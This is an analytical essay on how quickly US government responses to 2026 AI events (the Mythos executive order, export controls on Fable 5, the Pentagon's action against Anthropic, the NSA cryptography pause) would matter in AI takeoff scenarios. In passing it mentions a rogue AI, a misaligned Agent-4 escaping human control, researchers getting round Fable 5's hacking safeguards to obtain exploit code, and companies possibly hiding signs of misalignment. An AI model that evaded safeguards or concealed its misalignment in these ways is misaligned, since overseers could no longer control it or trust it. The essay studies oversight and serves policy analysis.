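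The players also had to decide whom to act against. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately. The government could hardly do both, so a President who acted decisively on a wrong guess might mobilize against the country whose help he needed most. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* include plenty of conflict between the United States and China, but their American leaders usually know which danger they are facing.

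Robot Insurgency can't show whether officials would act before anyone died. Smith and colleagues chose crises because they expect most American policy on AGI to emerge from specific incidents rather than from rules made in advance. The exercise therefore assumes the reactive government that Ball describes. The format also makes action easier than it would be in Washington. A facilitator convenes the meeting, the players discuss options from an imaginary staff, and nobody has to make an agency obey. The players represent their departments only loosely, so they have less reason to fight over control than the Air Force and the CIA did in 1962.

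RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France found reasons to hesitate. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government funds and publicly supports the model's developer. The players had trouble deciding when the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Moving against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had failed to govern it. The White House could have the same problem with OpenBrain, since it protects the company for most of 2027 and then helps run it.

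Two Moonshots is the exercise most relevant to the dispute about speed. In it, American intelligence agencies report that China intends to reach AGI within 12 months, and then a leading US company announces that it already has and asks for the government's support. According to Predd and colleagues, the players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. Their recommendations then depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected AGI to give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted aggressive measures and accepted that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up part of America's lead for an understanding with China.

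All of these players faced the same scenario and still disagreed, which suggests that the speed of AI affects a government mainly through how fast its officials believe it is moving. In a real takeoff, advisers who had read *AI 2027* and advisers who had read "AI as Normal Technology" could hear the same briefing and give the President opposite advice.

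## The US order on early access to frontier models, June 2026

Exercises that open with a catastrophe can't show whether officials would act before one. The Trump administration faced a real decision of this kind in 2026. In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computers. Eight weeks later, the President signed an order inviting companies to show such models to the government before releasing them.

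### What officials knew, and when

Mythos can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them without human help. In tests it found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026* (2026). Anthropic thought a wide release would be too dangerous, so it gave the model to a small group of companies, which could use it to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar.

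Anthropic itself briefed senior officials on what Mythos could do in both attack and defense before the limited release, the Miami Herald reports. About a week before the announcement, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report cited by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that on April 7, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about Mythos.

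Treasury Secretary Bessent led the response to a hacking tool, an unusual role for someone in his position. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, traces his interest to warnings from banks that advanced AI could endanger the systems they use to send each other money. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026.

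Bessent reportedly thought the government was moving too slowly, and clashed with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, over the pace of the work and who was responsible for what (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*). The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests of new models, according to a Washington Post story cited by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. These disputes fit Allison's bargaining model well.

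The administration acted even as its officials argued. On April 30 it reportedly told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organizations. On May 5 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that it would test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). This was a big change for an administration that had revoked Biden's testing requirements on its first day.

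The policy wasn't consistent, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Kahn, the White House paid less attention to how widely OpenAI shared it.

### The draft that Trump withdrew

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Under the May draft, companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered this about as mild as a serious response could be, and noted that most of the draft concerned the government's own computer defenses.

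The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony for the order on May 21. Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

That much is on the record. The accounts of who persuaded him rely on anonymous sources:

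- **David Sacks**, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly telephoned him that morning. Days earlier, Sacks had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose the order. He is said to have warned Trump that voluntary testing could turn into licensing, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.
- **Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg**, whose companies both develop AI, also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Accounts differ on whether they reached him before or after he canceled the ceremony.
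- **Officials inside the White House** were receptive to these arguments, especially at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office, Semafor reports.

One of Axios' sources had a simpler explanation, which was that Trump "just hates regulation."

Trump had political reasons to sign the order as well as to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored it, according to Kahn, and Bessent reportedly wanted it signed. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked for a stronger measure, under which the government would test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% wanted the government to test models before release.

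He signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony and with little publicity. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary gained a role in the consultations. The lobbying may have caused the delay and the shorter period, but it didn't stop the order.

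### How the order works

The order, number 14409, applies to what it calls a "covered frontier model." This is a model whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold set by the government. The threshold is classified, and so are the tests. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the main provisions, which work roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop the tests within 60 days, in consultation with other officials.
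2. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. The NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
4. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

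The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a participating company could give the government much less time.

The order makes participation voluntary and states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. The May draft contained the same provision, so it wasn't a concession to Sacks. The President may not have given up much by including it, either. Just Security argues that he couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a new law or some existing legal authority, and that the courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

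Federal agencies had firmer obligations. Within 30 days, the officials in charge of military and intelligence networks had to make cyber defense a priority, CISA had to issue binding instructions for civilian agencies, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. These deadlines were for giving instructions and setting priorities, which is much easier than securing the networks. The government was also short of staff. The order gave officials 60 days to expand hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment program that had brought in only 10 employees between December and late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

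Lennett quotes two critics with opposite complaints. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order was voluntary in name only and feared that officials would use it to control much more than security. Thierer's view soon began to look more accurate than Sanders's.

### Export controls ten days later

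Anthropic released two new models on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To comply, it shut both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

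The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that much weaker models could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its letter or its evidence. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30.

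OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request, and said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8. It argues that no company can regard a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as creating an involuntary approval system.

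They are probably right about the pressure on companies. But the arrangement lacked the published standards and appeals process that a licensing system normally has. The government could stop a release without having a general rule for which releases to stop.

### Carrying out the order

Officials finished the framework for early access by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House didn't intend to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), though the order doesn't require the framework itself to be secret. Companies outside the meetings didn't know what was in it, and America's allies didn't know whether they could count as trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed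 what outsiders couldn't find out, including which models it covers.

The secrecy extended to testing. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Next Web reports that the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate AI-powered cyber defense. The agencies met the August deadline, which shows they could produce a document in 60 days, but outsiders have little way to judge whether the tests are good or whether federal networks are any safer.

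A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read it were big ones and that open-source developers were mostly left out. The policy, which Sacks opposed as a burden on the industry, may therefore help the industry's largest companies.

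Congress contributed very little to this arrangement. A House subcommittee scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for the week Trump signed the order, and several senators later wrote to ask how the framework worked. The summer's bills on audits and emergency shutdowns would have provided some of the missing legal authority, but no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the President temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a later President could drop the arrangement as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

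### How long the response took

The response lag depends on what counts as a response. The lag in the table starts with the bank meeting on April 7, because by then the danger was clear enough for two of the country's top financial officials to call that meeting. Some officials knew about Mythos at least several days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | The administration opposes wider access to Mythos | 23 |
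| May 5 | CAISI announces new testing agreements | 28 |
| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing | 44 |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order | 56 |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls on two models | 66 |
| August 1 | Deadline for the framework, which officials meet | 116 |

The government needed about three weeks to object to one company's plans, eight to settle on a policy and almost seventeen to write the rules. Yet it restricted Fable 5 just three days after the model's release. It could apply existing export controls by sending a letter, whereas a system for testing models before release required several agencies to agree on something new. This is similar to the difference between relief payments and virus tests during Covid.

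The lag may be even longer than seventeen weeks. The framework was complete by August 1, but the White House wouldn't say when companies would start using it.

### What each side can claim

People who find scenario governments too passive can fairly say that the US government acted before a disaster. Its President disliked regulation and had wealthy allies lobbying against the order, yet it reversed its policy within two months. It also interfered with releases, and restricted Fable 5 over a much smaller danger than Agent-3-mini poses in *AI 2027*, where the government lets OpenBrain release the model despite fearing what terrorists could do with it.

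The episode also gives *AI 2027* some support. Trump said he postponed the order because America must stay ahead of China, the same reason the fictional President gives for protecting OpenBrain. The order is about hacking, a threat that security agencies already understand, and its test for covered models doesn't measure whether an AI might escape human control. Because the order focuses on models' release, it wouldn't require a company to disclose a model like Agent-4 that it used only for its own research.

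The canceled ceremony and the quarrels between agencies give plenty of evidence to critics who find scenario governments too decisive. A few phone calls may have been enough to delay a voluntary program that the relevant departments had negotiated for weeks. It is hard to imagine the same officials smoothly merging five AI companies, as the government does in the slowdown ending, or running the inspections that *AI 2040* requires.

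But the export controls make one part of the slowdown ending more believable, because a President with a usable law and a cooperative company can evidently stop a model very quickly. After a single letter, Anthropic shut off a product that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It complied the same day, although it thought the decision was wrong. Taking over the company would be much harder, and so would knowing when to stop the model. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the government used its strongest measure on a minor problem.

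### Why one case proves little

The outcome also depended heavily on timing. Someone studying the episode on May 22 would have concluded that a few executives could veto even the mildest AI policy. By June 2 that conclusion looked wrong, and by June 12 the government was doing something much more drastic than the policy the executives had opposed. A different President might have signed the first draft or never asked for one.

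The warning was also unusually easy to act on. Anthropic brought it to the government voluntarily, could demonstrate the danger with real software flaws, and had already limited the release. Bankers understood the threat and had direct access to the Treasury secretary. A company that discovered signs of misalignment in its best model might have weaker evidence and more reason to hide it. No industry would be as well placed as the banks were to warn the government.

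## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic and the NSA's request for a pause

A few weeks before Mythos alarmed the White House, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In the fall, the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and its competitors to hold back one kind of research. The Pentagon dispute is well documented because it went to court, but most of the information about the NSA's request comes from anonymous sources.

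### The deadline of February 27

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was a trusted supplier to American defense and intelligence agencies. They had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had a Top Secret clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms had always prohibited military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down.

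In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage the military's systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would imply that the military needed Claude, which was hard to reconcile with labeling its maker a security risk.

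Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letters, dated March 3, made Anthropic the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

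The government threatened or used four different powers:

| Power | What the government wanted to do with it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions | Hegseth threatened to use it but didn't |
| Presidential directive | End all federal use of Anthropic's products | A California judge blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
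| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law on military purchasing | Exclude Anthropic from national security systems | The same judge ruled the designation unlawful in August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains | Exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's technology purchases | An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September |

The episode is strong evidence that an American government will coerce a leading AI company. It makes Aschenbrenner's Project a little easier to imagine, though the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's product, not control of its research.

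### What each side argued

The government's main objection was to a private company setting limits on military decisions. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would ever have a veto over the military.

Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Officers would understandably not want to make that call during a battle. Michael also worried that Anthropic might disable or alter a model in wartime. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or change critical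 technology is a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

Anthropic argued that it knew the limits of its own models and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws hadn't anticipated, so a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

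Anthropic also gave evidence that once the Pentagon has a model, the company can't alter it, shut it off, or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government didn't rebut this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it. That is a reasonable worry, since tests can miss hidden behavior, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

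The lawsuits were about whether the Pentagon could declare Anthropic a danger to national security, and whether it had done so because of the company's public criticism. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another supplier.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the government had relied on two different laws. Seventeen days later, on March 26, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures challenged in the San Francisco case.

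The Washington court was more cautious, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to move quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Dean Ball, the former White House official, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and groups ranging from civil liberties organizations to Catholic theologians filed their own. One outside brief supported the government.

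In her full ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had broken the military purchasing law. The Pentagon had worked with the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. It mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The memo described Anthropic as hostile, but two days after its date, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

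The government answered that it would have reached the same conclusion even if Anthropic had said nothing in public, and that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if the dispute had been about speech. Lin thought the negotiations instead showed that officials wanted to make an example of the company and would then have quietly done business with it. Her reading fits the dates better, although one part of a government can negotiate in good faith while another prepares a punishment, which is consistent with Allison's view of government.

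Four weeks later, on September 25, the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough reason to consider the continued use of Claude a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). He considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk.

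The rulings differ partly because they applied different laws. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by "an adversary," while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person," which makes it much easier to apply to an American company that has merely disagreed with the Pentagon. The courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found unlawful retaliation, while the majority in Washington found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit.

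On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

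### A forceful measure with little preparation

The government quickly stopped using Claude where that was easy. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, however, gave itself six months to remove a product it had called a threat to national security, and told Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. This suggests that a military can't easily punish a company whose AI it depends on without also hurting itself.

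The Pentagon's legal work was poor. The law Hegseth cited in Lin's case requires the Secretary to decide in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but the government's records didn't show that officials had considered any. The law also gave him no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. When Lin asked about that ban, a government lawyer told her it was no longer part of the case, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon also admitted that it had made procedural errors.

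Other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's help. By mid-April, the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration. Yet Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation in early June.

Even so, the measure led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue during 2026. A government can frighten an AI company without being well organized, but it would need to be much better organized to run one, or to shut down one dangerous model while leaving the rest of the industry alone.

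### Whether courts could matter in a takeoff

Lin took only 17 days to stop the President and the Pentagon, though Kokotajlo and colleagues dismiss the courts partly for being too slow. If the President in *AI 2027* had nationalized OpenBrain in mid-February 2027 and the company had sued, an order as fast as Lin's would have come in early March, around the time OpenBrain gets its first superhuman coder. A ruling that took 200 days, like the one in Washington, would have come in early September, when OpenBrain has Agent-4. Courts could therefore temporarily block a government's action early in the story, but might not decide whether it was legal until the action no longer mattered.

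The suggestion that courts are too deferential to the President has more support. The Washington judges were reluctant to interfere with the military during a conflict, and they would probably be even more reluctant if the President said China was two months behind in a race for superintelligence. Anthropic also had an unusually strong case in California because Trump and Hegseth had announced their motives on social media, and a more careful administration might have won there too.

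Courts also can't act until somebody sues. Anthropic had a strong reason to sue because the government was threatening its business, but OpenBrain works closely with the White House and has no such reason. The people who might want a judge to stop Agent-4 don't know about it until October, and even then they would have to show that OpenBrain was violating their legal rights. It is therefore quite believable that the courts play no part in the race ending.

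The absence of courts is harder to accept in the slowdown ending. Any of the five companies that lose their computing power could ask a judge for an order like Lin's, and a delay of even a few weeks would upset the President's plan. The plan therefore works only if all five cooperate.

The Anthropic case also gives people a reason not to rely on the courts to reduce the danger from AI. The rules Lin used to protect a company from a government that wanted fewer restrictions on AI could also protect a company from a government that wanted more. A President who tried to stop a dangerous model would need clear legal authority and a much better record of the evidence than the Pentagon had.

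### The NSA and code-breaking research

The NSA's request concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the leading AI companies had been discussing it since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

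The government then asked for a pause. The press reported the request in December, but it appears to date from the fall. Reuters' anonymous sources, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), say that Anthropic had been holding back this research since October, that Google's nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI also paused. But VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

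On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA published a separate notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

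Three days later, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to ease concerns with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

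The companies' statement didn't announce or confirm a pause, or say when research would resume. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The reports of a pause could still be true, since a company can comply with a request it disagrees with.

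### Arguments for and against holding back

The government has a good reason to want a delay. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, and until that's done, anyone who learned how to break the current kind could read secrets or steal money. Even a secret discovery is dangerous if a spy can copy it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the joint statement that the government was right to make the decisions in this case, because code-breaking is a huge national security issue. He also called encryption a special case, so he wasn't conceding the same power over other research.

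The companies also have a good argument. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If American researchers stop trying, foreign researchers will keep looking for further weaknesses, and defenders will learn about them later. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because no government can keep "a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources pointed out that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

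Which side is right depends on how far behind foreign researchers are and how quickly everyone can switch to the newer encryption. A short delay would help little if foreign researchers were already close to finding the same weaknesses, but it would be valuable if they needed another year and defenders used that year to switch.

The NSA may want more than a pause. According to Geo News, it has shown the companies proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and would let the agency see any important findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. The rules could shut many foreign researchers out of the work, as happens to some of OpenBrain's staff in *AI 2027*.

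The NSA also has mixed motives for the request. It both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, so a rule giving it the first look at every new weakness could help it spy as well as defend. The request does still address a real danger from AI.

### A narrow kind of restraint

The NSA's request is still the closest thing yet to what a government would need to do in a takeoff. The June order concerned officials' access to models before release. The NSA asked companies to stop doing something inside their own laboratories before any disaster had occurred, and at least some of them apparently did. They stopped despite the competition with China, which the committee in *AI 2027* gives as a reason to keep using Agent-4.

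But pausing cryptography research disrupts a company much less than pausing work on improving its models. A company can stop looking for weaknesses in encryption and continue with nearly everything else, including the research that would produce its next model. The NSA also understands codes better than almost anyone and needed no new theory to see why breaking them would be dangerous, but it has much less experience judging whether a model is misaligned.

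The Pentagon dispute had even less to do with losing control of AI. The government used its power to remove two restrictions, one of which existed partly because Anthropic thought its models might make fatal mistakes. Officials could reply that a strong military makes the country safer, and that the law and their own rules already limited what they would do. Either way, the Pentagon's willingness to threaten a company is weak evidence of whether it would do so to stop a dangerous AI.

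Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge a government's willingness to act and its competence. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, anyone who counted only the government's public measures in the fall of 2026 would have thought it more passive than it was. Legislators can't easily supervise a secret arrangement, and courts can't review a request unless a company challenges it.

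## How fast AI is moving compared with how fast governments respond

The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 took effect the same day, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify. The same government, working at these speeds, could seem responsive in a long takeoff and passive in a short one.

### The same government at three speeds

In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August. It becomes superintelligent at research in November and at everything in December, nine months after the first step. Kokotajlo and colleagues think events could move up to about five times faster or slower, so the same steps might take from eight weeks to 45 months.

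The table compares those lengths with the time that some real measures took. Each time runs from the event that prompted the measure, except that the court ruling is timed from the lawsuit and the contract from the request for bids.

| Measure | Example | Time it took | 8-week takeoff | 9-month takeoff | 45-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter using an existing power | Export controls on Fable 5 (2026) | 3 days | In time | In time | In time |
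| Emergency court ruling | Anthropic's first win in California (2026) | 17 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Executive order | Order on frontier models (2026) | 8 weeks to sign, 17 to write the rules | Too late | In time | In time |
| Treaty on sharing information | Convention on reporting nuclear accidents (1986) | 6 months | Too late | In time | In time |
| Law creating a new regulator | Atomic Energy Act (1946) | 12 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
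| Large new contract | The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract (2018–19) | 15 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Treaty limiting an industry | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1985–89) | 43 months | Too late | Too late | Barely in time |

In a 45-month takeoff, this government does everything in the table. It passes a law in the first year and has almost three more years to correct it. In a nine-month takeoff, it gets as far as an executive order with rules and an agreement to share information, but Congress is still debating when superintelligence arrives. In an eight-week takeoff, the President signs the order on about the last day. Someone reading the eight-week story would call the government passive, though its officials worked just as fast as in the longer takeoffs.

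Even these comparisons overstate how much time governments have, because a measure has to take effect before AI is superintelligent. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Agent-4 arrives in September, six months after the superhuman coder. If that is the deadline, governments have between five weeks and 30 months, and a treaty like the Montreal Protocol would come too late at any of these takeoff speeds.

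The lags also vary a lot within each kind of measure. Congress authorized military force three days after September 11 and approved Covid relief in eight weeks, but those laws gave money or authority to people who already knew how to use it. The Atomic Energy Act, which had to create a commission to control a new technology, became law almost a year after Hiroshima, even though nobody doubted that the bomb worked. After Lehman Brothers failed, Congress took 22 months to pass its main reform of financial regulation.

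Treaties show a similar difference. A convention requiring countries to tell each other about nuclear accidents was in force six months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut production of profitable chemicals, took longer. Scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Plan A would require much more than either treaty did.

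Contracting can be faster than the table suggests if the government already has a contract with the company. The Pentagon took 15 months to award the JEDI cloud contract and canceled it in 2021 after a legal fight, but officials in *AI 2027* add terms to OpenBrain's existing contract.

### When the clock starts

The time a government has to respond to an AI takeoff is the length of the takeoff, plus any advance warning, minus any delay before officials find out.

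Secrecy and early warning matter most when AI moves fastest. If a company hid its superhuman coder for three months, officials would still have 42 months to respond in a 45-month takeoff. In a nine-month takeoff they would have six, which is too short to pass the Atomic Energy Act and only just long enough to agree the Chernobyl convention. In an eight-week takeoff, they would learn of the coder only after the takeoff had ended. If officials instead got a convincing warning a year before the superhuman coder, they would have 57 months, 21 months and 14 months respectively, so even the eight-week takeoff would leave enough time to pass a law.

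Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long the delay can be. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated research. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

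METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on July 15 may already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amended securities filing, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

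If METR's suspicion is right, the announcement came 118 days after the threshold was crossed, about as long as the government took to write the rules under the June order. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, so the delay did no obvious harm. But the threshold is meant to provide an early warning, and a four-month delay would take up almost half of a nine-month takeoff.

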